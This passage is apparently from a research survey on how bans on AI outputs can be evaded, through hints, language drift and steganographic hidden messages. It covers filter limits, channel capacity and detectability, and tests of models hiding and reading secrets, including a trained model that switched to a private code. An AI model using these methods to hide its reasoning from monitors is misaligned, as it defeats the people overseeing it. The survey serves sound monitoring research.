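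To penalise misleading truths directly, a developer would first need to identify them. In the human studies by Liang and colleagues, raters' agreement when labelling such statements was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model judge matched the majority view fairly well, and matched it completely where at least 80% of raters agreed. But in the many cases where people disagree, the penalty would enforce one contested reading.

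### How well models recognise implicature

If an enforcer understands hints as well as the intended reader does, hinting offers less protection. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five language models and people interpreted implied meaning. GPT-4o came consistently close to the human readings, while smaller models did worse and had uneven weaknesses. *Understand the Implication* (2025) likewise describes how small models often struggle with implied meaning, and trains them to reason about it before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably much better than those tested. Model size still matters, because a company that checks every message has a reason to use a small, cheap model.

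A model that can recognise an implicature also won't necessarily look for one. The agents in the office simulation usually reasoned correctly at first about what they had to keep private. Before posting a message, however, they tended to check it for explicit names, and so enforced a concept-level constraint on themselves with something close to a word list. One noted that its message "does not name any incident, does not name Bob". Messages of this kind called the pairing on a task "a hard constraint", and anyone who knew the pairing, including Bob, could work out the rest from that.

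Even an enforcer that understood a text perfectly couldn't always be certain what it refers to. In the kettle shop, an enforcer that knows everything the informed customer knows can conclude only that "consider other models" is 75% likely to refer to a defective kettle, unless it inspects the kettle.

### Limits that no filter can escape

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a perfect filter is possible even in principle. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed slurs, from semantic rules about what a text means or does. A program can check syntactic rules exactly. They give three arguments about the limits of enforcing semantic rules.

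The first concerns text that contains computer programs. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would ever print the word "defective". Someone could put any calculation before an instruction to print that word, and the filter's result would show whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this. Rice's theorem extends his result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, so judging programs by their behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly in all cases.

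The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, though they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. A filter could also judge most ordinary programs correctly, or reject every program it can't verify, without contradicting the theorem.

Their next argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a reader may know a rule for turning one text into another, and the model can apply this rule but the filter doesn't have it. Suppose also that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the change, since the reader can recover it. Any harmless text could then be a forbidden one in altered form, so the filter has to forbid everything to exclude every such case, and otherwise it has to permit everything.

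This conclusion follows from counting any possible hidden meaning as a violation. A note about the weather could be a coded warning about kettles, but almost none are, so a filter that used probabilities would let it through. As with codewords, a hidden message also reaches only readers who have learned the model's convention, and most have not.

The third argument, which requires no secret, is that permitted answers can combine into forbidden content for someone who knows how they fit together. A customer might learn on different days that the supplier has changed the switch, that the shop has ordered extra return labels and that the staff all own the blue model. None of these facts breaks the rule against discussing defects, but together they are good evidence that the red kettle is defective. A filter that judges each text separately can't detect this, however accurately it interprets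 each one. Tracking what each customer has already been told would help, but customers could still combine the answers with facts from elsewhere.

### Filters with limited computing power

A filter can fail in practice even when a correct answer exists, if finding it takes too long. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study this case using assumptions from cryptography, mainly that time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody can solve such a puzzle without a set amount of computation, however many machines they use.

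Ball and colleagues prove that for some language models, filters can't distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones if they run much faster than the model. They also prove that for any language model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety, and that a model's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence.

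These are proofs that such models can exist, and the paper describes the behaviour of some of them as contrived. It defends the results by noting that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. For instance, an obscure flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain let an attacker take more than $60 million in 2016. The paper also defends assuming that the filter is weaker than the model, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead.

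The results apply less strongly to a ban on telling people something. A customer has to understand the message at the counter, without hours of computation, so a filter with the customer's knowledge could usually understand it too. A hint gets past the filter by relying on knowledge that the model and the customer share but the filter lacks, such as knowledge of the ban. Ball and colleagues also consider models and users that share a secret, and the limits then hold for more powerful filters. But existence proofs don't show that ordinary training would produce a shared secret, and the small models that Skaf and colleagues trained had trouble finding even a two-letter code.

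### What a wider ban costs

An imperfect filter can still be useful if it makes violations difficult or unrewarding enough. Glukhov and colleagues themselves say that risks can be reduced, and they recommend following computer security, which uses measures such as access controls and monitoring to manage problems that have no complete solution. The same holds in training, where a codeword is no better than silence if the enforcer catches it often enough. A proof that some codeword will always escape detection doesn't show that the codeword is easy to find or worth using.

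Catching more violations usually means blocking more legitimate speech. Suppose one message in a thousand conveys forbidden content, and a filter blocks 95% of these messages but also 2% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it correctly blocks 950 and wrongly blocks 19,980. More than 95% of the blocked messages are then legitimate, even though the filter classifies about 98% of all messages correctly. When forbidden content is rare, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more to ordinary users than the detection rate.

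Hints make this trade-off worse because their wording is ordinary. If the shop's filter blocked every "consider other models", a quarter of the blocked replies would concern good kettles, and the share would be larger in a shop with fewer defects. A strict rule against untruth also forbids some useful statements. Someone who says dinner is at six when it will be served at 6:01 has said something false but told the guests what they need to know. *Truth and Deception* (2026), a theoretical study of speakers who bear separate costs for lying and for deceiving, warns that strict penalties for literal untruth may punish statements that are more informative than a literal description.

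The safest filter permits only replies that somebody has approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues note that this prevents unexpected outputs but makes the model less useful. The list of approved replies also can't depend on the facts. If the shop's filter could inspect the kettles and blocked replies only for defective ones, a customer who noticed a blocked reply would know the kettle was defective. To prevent this, the owner has to block replies about good kettles too, for example by banning every comment on a kettle's condition, but then customers can't find out that a good kettle is fine.

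## Semantic drift when training rewards only results

Even when a system may write only replies from an approved list, those replies can come to mean something different to whoever acts on them. Two models trained together and rewarded only for the result can start using ordinary words in their own way, even when nothing is banned. Researchers call this language drift. They first studied it in pairs of small models cooperating on a task, and more recently in the written reasoning of single, much larger models.

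### A translation relay

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected two translation models. The first translated French photo captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Each had already learned its language pair from other texts. Joint training then rewarded the first model when its English made the correct German more probable, and taught the second to produce correct German from whatever English it received, without rewarding either for writing or reading proper English.

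The captions also had human English versions, so the researchers could measure how far the English had drifted. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Joint training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times, but the second model still wrote the German for an older man.

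In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". The human captions in the development set used "child" 35 times, and the model wrote "punk" in 15 of those cases. No training text linked the two words, so the models must have adopted this meaning during joint training. This differs from the euphemism treadmill, in which people replace a word because it has become unpleasant. "Child" had not become unpleasant, but either word earned the same reward as long as the German output was correct.

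Most of the improvement in German didn't require drift. When the researchers froze the first model and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.4.

### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

To counter this drift, Lee and colleagues also rewarded the first model for good English, using a separate language model that scored how probable each message was as English. They tried a second reward, called visual grounding, for messages that matched the photo according to a model trained on images and captions.

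| What joint training rewarded | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before joint training) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German and match with the photo | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| German and fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| German, fluent English and match with the photo | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The fluency reward restored much of the grammar, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In the paper's example, "democracy is a political system" would satisfy a fluency reward even if the message was supposed to describe two elephants and a lion. The failures in the actual runs were milder. With the fluency reward alone, the messages overused common words and quotation marks, and a few words still changed meaning. The researchers saw no changes in meaning when they used both rewards.

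*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as in "it is camping camping". Semantic drift changes what words refer to, as when one of the paper's models used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the trained partner interprets a message differently from a human reader, which can happen even when the message is fluent and accurate.

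One experiment used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. A pair that started without any English reached 98% accuracy, but people who read the speaker's messages did no better than chance. A speaker that started from a captioning model and was then trained on the game's reward reached 82% with its partner and 62% with people. Adding KL regularisation narrowed the gap, with accuracy of 79% with its partner and 69% with people.

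In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so everything it sent was true and in good English. When training affected only this choice, people scored 92% and the trained listener 88%. When training could also change how both models processed images, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess, but the listener picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair might have used the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. As with implicature, the information came from the choice of sentence, but an outsider could not work it out.

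### Five hundred permitted instructions

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied drift in a strategy game where an instructor model chose from a fixed list of the 500 most common instructions written by human players, and an executor model moved the units. Both models first learned from human games, then trained together on wins and losses. Afterwards, the executor sometimes built spearmen when the instruction asked for swordmen. Unlike with "punk", the new meaning was useful. Jacob and colleagues suggest that it arose because spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that misreads the instruction wins more often.

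Their remedy was to have several instructors share one executor, each playing under different rules. They proved that this works in a very small game, in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". Suppose the triangle calls for red. The executor obeys each instruction 60% of the time, but the instructor sends the correct one only 30% of the time. Training can either correct the instructor or reverse how the executor reads the words, and the habit further from 50% prevails. Here the instructor's habit is further, so the executor learns to treat "push red" as "push blue".

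If a second instructor is added whose game rewards the opposite buttons, and both instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel at first. Each instructor then adapts to how the executor already interprets the words, which makes that interpretation more useful in both games. The words keep their meaning as long as the executor starts out more likely to obey than not.

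In the full strategy game, training on three sets of rules reduced drift but did not eliminate it. The probability that the executor built something other than the unit named, summed over the unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. When paired with an instructor that had learned only from people, the executor trained under several sets of rules won 60.7% of its games, while the one trained under a single set won 48.4%.

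### Remedies that need to stay on

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the translation relay to test a remedy that needs no photos or extra games. They copied the current model, trained the copy briefly on the task, had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps, and then repeated the cycle. The method relies on an idea from research on how languages pass between generations, that brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than odd ones.

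Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points in their setup and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German by 12.6 points and left English about where it had started. But when the researchers stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while German kept improving, so the method had limited the drift without removing the pressure behind it.

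Another approach is to keep training on human text alongside the task. Giving more weight to the human text stopped the drift, but the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that this approach also collapsed suddenly late in training, after about 150,000 steps. Seeded iterated learning instead left the model worse at predicting what human translators wrote. Combining the two methods avoided the collapse and reduced this second problem.

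### Drift as distance from human language

A model that reasons in writing is its own reader, so training can change both ends of the message at once. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse what happens when training rewards only the correctness of the final answer. They define drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

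Here π is the model's distribution over reasoning and answers, and P_human is the distribution of what people would write given the same prompt. Nobody can calculate P_human, but the proofs only require it to be fixed. The KL divergence is an average over human texts, so drift is large when the model assigns very low probability to text that people would write. If the model assigns any such text zero probability, drift is infinite.

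The first theorem is that rewarding only correct answers permits unlimited drift. The proof mixes the starting model with a growing share of a second model, which always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. The expected reward never falls below its starting value, because strange reasoning isn't penalized. As the second model's share grows, the probability of every other output shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit.

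The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. The proof assumes that every possible text has at least a tiny probability in the distribution the examples are drawn from. The training loss increases when the model makes the examples improbable, and it would become infinite if the model gave zero probability to any text the examples might contain. As long as the loss never rises above its initial value, the model can't push the probability of human writing arbitrarily close to zero.

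According to the third theorem, any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model could achieve. A perfect model always gives the correct answer, so it assigns zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give. This makes its drift infinite, so every model within a finite limit must be imperfect. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the highest-reward model within the limit would improve its reward, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

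### What the theorems leave open

These results describe what can happen, not what usually happens. In the first theorem, a training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward doesn't fall, whether or not a real training method would produce it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that reward on answers allows drift but doesn't cause it, and that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run. The limit in the second theorem can also be enormous, and it depends on the examples, which may come from a model that has drifted.

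KL regularisation changes the first result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the optimum implies that no text can become less probable than exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. Drift can therefore exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β. This limit is 4 when β is 0.25 but 1,000 when β is 0.001, which is too loose to be much use. At the optimum, strange wording becomes relatively more common only if it led the reference model to correct answers more often.

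The definition doesn't match illegibility very well either. Suppose people explain a sum in two ways, equally often. A model that uses the first explanation 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1% has a drift of 2.76, although everything it writes is ordinary English. A model that writes gibberish half the time and splits the rest equally between the two explanations has a drift of only 0.69.

This matters most for the third theorem. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can satisfy it, with the written reasoning unchanged, but they still count this as language drift. They argue that typical human reasoning leads to the wrong answer on a problem most people get wrong, so a model that keeps writing such reasoning but answers correctly must be using the words differently.

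The model could also ignore its reasoning, or write sound reasoning more often than people do. Suppose people reason soundly and answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same kinds of explanation in the same language but makes fewer mistakes. At 99% accuracy its drift is 0.14, at 99.9% it is 0.37, and at 100% it is infinite, even though no word has changed its meaning. A drift limit of 0.37 would lower this model's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the theorem doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable greatly reduces accuracy.

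The theorem also doesn't cover training that stops before reaching the best possible reward, as all real training does. In the translation relay, the rewards for fluency and for matching the photo reduced drift and also improved the German translations.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) gives an example of correct results following wrong statements. It examines a vision model that names the object a request refers to and draws a box around it. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the box. The share of 10,000 test cases with a correct box but a wrongly named object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%, even though the model had first learned from written examples of reasoning. The increase is small, and it may have occurred because the box depended less on the stated object, not because the names had acquired new meanings.

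### Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model has to learn something new. If the model can already solve a task, training can raise the probability of solutions it already writes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training favours nearby solutions, which in this case would keep the model's language close to the original. On an unfamiliar task, training has to reinforce new behaviour, which may include new ways of using words.

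They tested this on school arithmetic problems with three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model in five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning on human solutions. Before training, Qwen already answered about 61% of the problems correctly, although it often continued past the answer and invented another question. Llama answered 8% correctly and Gemma 3%, so the task was much newer to them.

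To estimate drift, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other small models predict the answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama's and Gemma's reasoning, the predictions were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. For Qwen's, there was almost no difference.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Difference in legibility to other models | Difference in legibility between runs |
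|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The differences are areas under a curve across the ten cut-off points, and a negative number means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning. Comparing versions of similar accuracy gave much the same results.

In one problem, three customers buy one DVD each, two buy two each, and three buy none. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote that the "total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs" was 2 × 2 = 4. It had already stated that there were two such customers, so the phrase now meant the number of DVDs they bought. The final answer, 7, was correct. Replacing the models' reasoning with reasoning from another problem made their original answers much less probable, which shows that they used what they wrote.

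In the last column of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. Llama and Gemma runs understood one another less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests that each run had drifted differently. Skaf and colleagues similarly found that under a ban, different runs used different letters for heads and tails. If this also holds for large models, a developer can't assume that another run of the same model will understand the reasoning it is supposed to check.

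The comparison favours fine-tuning, though. The fine-tuned runs all imitated the same tidy human solutions, so they would be expected to follow one another. Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong after reinforcement learning, so a reader may fail to predict their answers because the reasoning is muddled, not because its words have new meanings. With only three models, the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tasks could also reflect some other difference between Qwen and the other two. Sullivan and Koller name the small models and the single dataset as limitations, and have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

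### Odd language in deployed models

Larger models provide more striking examples, but less evidence about the cause. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the testing organisation METR. The model writes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before turning to its final code. Sullivan and Koller also describe work by Jose (2025), who found illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning in several leading models. Removing these passages considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using them, although cutting text from the middle of a chain of thought could also disrupt it in other ways.

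Users see a milder form of this drift directly, and some now run the output of Anthropic's models through "Claudish-to-English" translators. In one example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." The original wording is closer to workplace jargon than to a private code. Programmers already use "land" for merging a change, and an outsider can learn the term.

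The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training rewarded correct answers and the right output format but, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes, did not directly consider the content of its reasoning. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes that reasoning as hard to read and prone to mixing languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek first trained its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language. According to the report, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the reasoning more readable.

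Sullivan and Koller see this loss as consistent with their third theorem. They also doubt that language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too. A Chinese word used in its normal sense hasn't changed meaning, even if an English reader can't understand it.

Other studies disagree about whether enforcing one language harms performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces English-Chinese mixing mainly to reinforcement learning on correct answers, and finds that models did better on a set of mathematics problems when allowed to mix languages. However, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved performance on questions written in other scripts. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the rule moves the model towards or away from a language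 it reasons well in.

### When drift meets a ban

Drift could make a ban easier to get around. If the researchers had banned "child" in the translation relay after "punk" had taken on its new meaning, the models would already have had a permitted substitute. The first model wrote "punk" in 43% of the relevant captions, and the second translated it correctly. The models would not have had to discover a code during training, which is where most of the coin-flip runs struggled.

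Such a substitute would also be hard to notice, because a list of banned words wouldn't catch it and the text would contain no strange strings. "A punk sits at a table" is a normal sentence, so nothing in it would lead even a classifier with perfect English to flag it. To discover the new meaning, someone would have to compare the text with something outside it, such as the French caption, the photo or the German translation. When the text is a model's own reasoning, the closest equivalent is to change a word and check whether the answer changes as the word's ordinary meaning would predict.

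No published experiment appears to have shown a ban leading an ordinary word to take over the forbidden meaning through training alone. Researchers have observed parts of this process separately. In the coin experiment, "R" and "L" replaced the banned words, but the letters stood out because they had no other role in the reasoning. "Sun" and "Moon" are ordinary words, but the prompt had told the model to use them. In the strategy game, "swordman" partly took on the meaning of "spearman" within a fixed list of human sentences, but the instructor could still ask for spearmen.

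Researchers could run a direct test in that game by deleting every instruction that mentions spearmen, training the two models again, and counting how often an order for swordmen produces spearmen. Spearmen would still help win games, but the instructor would have no literal way to request them.

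## Hidden messages in ordinary text

In steganography, the visible text can have nothing to do with the hidden message. The weather note spelled out a warning, whereas the order for swordmen that produced spearmen was still about soldiers. A language model under a ban could in principle also hide content in unrelated text. How useful that would be depends on how much an ordinary text can hide and who can read the hidden content.

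### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories gave the subject its standard example in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other. He passes on a message only if he can understand all of it, so the prisoners must hide the plan in messages that look innocent.

The prisoners in Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* worry that the warden will forge messages, so the warden lets them add a few bits to each message to prove who wrote it. Simmons explains that the prisoners can use some of these bits for secrets without changing the open message, but they lose the same number of bits of protection against forgery. For example, with 20 bits of protection, a random forgery succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for secrets, it succeeds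 once in 4,096.

Encryption wouldn't help the prisoners, because it hides a message's content but not its existence, and a warden who sees random characters already knows enough to separate the prisoners. A euphemism has a different weakness, since anyone who knows the situation can work out its subject. A good steganographic note about the weather makes complete sense as a note about the weather, so even a well-informed reader has nothing to work out.

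### Measuring how well a message is hidden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Innocent texts follow one probability distribution, P_C, and texts with hidden messages follow another, P_S. The warden sees a text and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

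D(P_C ‖ P_S) = sum over texts c of P_C(c) × log2(P_C(c)/P_S(c))

This is the KL divergence from the earlier sections, measured here in bits. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and the warden can only guess. If it is ε bits and the warden never accuses an innocent writer, he misses at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages. At 0.1 bits, he misses at least 93% of them.

Small differences add up, however. If the prisoners hide something in each of 100 independent messages, and each adds a difference of 0.1 bits, the total is 10 bits, and the prisoners are guaranteed only a 0.1% chance that the warden misses them all. Cachin shows that over many messages, a warden who tolerates a small rate of false accusations can get close to this limit.

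The measure depends on an accurate description of innocent text. If prisoners normally sent each other random bits, encrypted messages would count as perfectly hidden, but Cachin points out that no warden would allow such a correspondence. By the same measure, the codewords in the coin-flip experiment are poorly hidden, because innocent reasoning about coins mentions heads and tails. Skaf and colleagues call the codewords steganographic because they define the term relative to a particular monitor, in this case a string search.

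### How much a text can hold

A writer often has several equally natural ways to say something, and a choice among k of them can carry log2(k) bits. A choice among four wordings carries 2 bits, so a text with 20 such choices carries 40 bits, enough to pick out one message from about a trillion or to spell an eight-letter word.

Wordings are rarely equally natural, though, and a writer who keeps choosing odd ones will attract attention. To stay hidden, the writer has to use each wording about as often as innocent writers do. The capacity of a choice is then its entropy:

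H = −(sum over wordings of p × log2(p))

where p is the probability of each wording in innocent text.

| Probabilities of the four wordings | Bits per choice | Bits in 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 40.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 27.1 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 4.8 |

A writer in the second situation could ignore the usual preferences, use all four wordings equally often and still send 40 bits. But an identity in Cachin's paper implies that each bit above the entropy adds one bit to the relative entropy. With the extra 12.9 bits, the share of hidden messages that the warden is bound to miss would fall to about 0.013%.

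Cachin also proves that if the choices are independent and numerous enough, a writer can hide a message nearly as long as their total entropy while keeping the average detectability per choice as low as desired. But choices in real text depend on one another. A letter that opens formally usually closes formally too, so it can hide less than it could if those choices were independent.

In the kettle shop, limited capacity would hardly matter, because whether a kettle is defective is a single bit, and one free choice between two greetings could convey it. Hiding a long calculation in a model's reasoning would require far more capacity.

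### Why the reader needs a key

The customer would still have to know what the greetings mean. Cachin assumes that the warden knows the prisoners' whole method except for a secret key. In the simplest case, the prisoners sort possible letters into two equally likely groups. One group means "yes" and the other "no", and a random bit they agreed on in advance determines which is which. The warden can see which group a letter belongs to, but he can't learn the answer from that without the key. If there were no key, he could read the answer as easily as the other prisoner.

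The shop's chatbot cannot give customers a key in private, but two networks that train together, like the pair in the translation relay, can develop a shared convention without exchanging one.

### A network that hid photographs in maps

Something similar happened in CycleGAN, an image system that learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. A third network learned to tell generated maps from real ones, and the generated maps had to pass this test. The reconstructed photographs also had to match the originals.

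An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph, because it leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees. Yet when the researchers tested the system on new photographs, the reconstructions were almost perfect. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

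The researchers then amplified the local contrast in the maps. Areas that had looked blank contained fine variations, which a real map treated the same way did not show. To test whether the second network used these variations, the researchers added noise to the maps. Random changes of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Smoother noise had little effect, so the network was relying mostly on fine detail, not the visible map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

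Nobody had asked for a hidden message or banned anything, but the conditions for disguise were all present. Training rewarded reproducing the photograph's details, faint variations in the map passed the check for realism, and training could find those variations. This was much easier than finding a codeword is for a language model, because CycleGAN's training didn't depend on sampling a useful variation by chance. It could calculate how each small change to the map would affect the final photograph. The second network also became more sensitive to such changes during training, which made hiding information even easier.

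*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that the system could pass its test without learning what the designers wanted, such as which clusters of pixels represent buildings. Chu and colleagues suggested adding an extra channel to the map to carry the missing details openly. They hadn't yet tried this, but it would remove the reason for hiding the details instead of blocking one hiding place.

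### What language models can do when told to

Most tests of hidden messages in language models supply both the message and the code, so they measure the ability to hide messages rather than the inclination to do so. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 texts in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to hide a short message in an answer to an ordinary request. Each model then tried to recover the messages from its own texts, and a program separately checked whether each text contained its message.

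Earlier studies usually measured only whether the reader recovered the message, which can be misleading. In 168 texts, the program found a message that the reading model had missed. In another 706, the message followed a pattern that the instructions hadn't specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of these. These matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the same checks found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

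All three models also read the same 158 texts, of which Gemini had written 153. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. On another set of 72 texts by Gemini, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 when the researchers explained how to extract the message, so it had failed mainly because it had not been given the convention. GPT-5.4-mini improved less, from 16 to 30.

A correct answer didn't always mean that the model had read the text carefully. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one four times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Perhaps Gemini treated the changed letter as a spelling mistake and corrected it.

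These models are fairly small, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. The scores also don't show that the messages were well hidden, since some texts contained a visible string of code that any warden would have stopped.

### What models can learn

Training can make the ability more reliable. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, five models hid 32-bit secrets with every bit correct about half the time and scored only slightly lower on standard benchmarks.

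It is harder to tell whether a model has learned to hide something that nobody gave it. Cachin's measure requires a description of innocent text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because a developer collecting innocent examples would already have to know which ones contain hidden messages. Reasoning also varies so much between models that examples from one may not suit another.

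They propose measuring what different readers can do with the text. Suppose a model's written reasoning raises its own accuracy on a task from 50% to 90%, but raises the accuracy of a similar model from 50% to only 60%. The first reader gains 40 points and the second gains 10. Anwar and colleagues call the difference the steganographic gap, and divide it by the first reader's gain:

1 − 10/40 = 0.75

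They checked the measure on models they had trained to use codewords. For a model with four codewords, the gap was 0.92 when the other reader knew none of them and 0.29 when it knew two. Letting the other reader think for longer also narrowed the gap, because it more often worked out what the words meant.

A gap can also arise because the second reader is less capable, so the comparison needs several readers. The developer must also choose a task that the hidden information would help with. The method misses information that a model uses only later.

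One of their experiments comes close to a concept-level ban. A model summarised loan applications and then decided each case from its summary. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant accepted. Training penalised any explicit mention of nationality and pushed the model towards a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. Its decisions became about 90% accurate, whereas the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses would have given only 70%.

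The summaries therefore still conveyed something about the forbidden subject. But the original model, which hadn't had this training, predicted the decisions just as well from the same summaries, at 88%. Anyone can recognise a negative tone, so Anwar and colleagues don't count this as steganography. Neither model could tell an applicant's nationality from a summary, even though nationality had determined the summary's tone.

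Anwar and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a similar task for much longer. That model also used tone at first, but later switched to a private code that the original model couldn't use as well. This result is better evidence that training pressure can produce hidden messages than any test with a code supplied in advance, though it comes from a single artificial task.

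### Paraphrasing

During the Second World War, a US censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change would not have mattered to an innocent reader, but it ruined a hidden message that depended on the exact word.

A developer can do the same by having a second model rewrite a text in its own words. In the earlier example, the paraphraser replaces the writer's 20 choices with its own, and none of the 40 bits get through. The paraphrasing has to be thorough, but it can leave some of the original wordings in place. If the paraphraser keeps each original wording half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, at most about 9 bits can get through, whatever error correction the writer uses.

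Paraphrasing a text removes messages hidden in its exact wording but keeps those carried by its meaning. It therefore does little against hints, and it may not stop a codeword either. "A Tuesday kettle" could become "the kettle that arrived on Tuesday", and regular customers would still understand. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) also found that information carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning survives ordinary paraphrase better than information carried by its words.

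The rewriting can also remove things a developer wants to keep. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studies a model that learned mathematics from another model's solutions and also picked up that model's preference for an animal. The preference passes between models without a reader noticing, though it isn't a message in the prisoners' sense.

| What the researchers paraphrased | Preference for the animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
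|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | about 78% |
| The problems only | 22% | about 78% |
| The solutions, in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| The solutions, each in one pass | 5% | 53% |

The paraphrases made in one pass were often much shorter than the originals, so some of the accuracy was probably lost because steps were missing, not just because the wording changed.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that if a developer paraphrases only occasionally, a model could carry out many hidden steps between rewrites and then state the result plainly. The paraphraser would delete the steps but keep the result. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak one may lose important content and a copy of the suspect model might cooperate with it.

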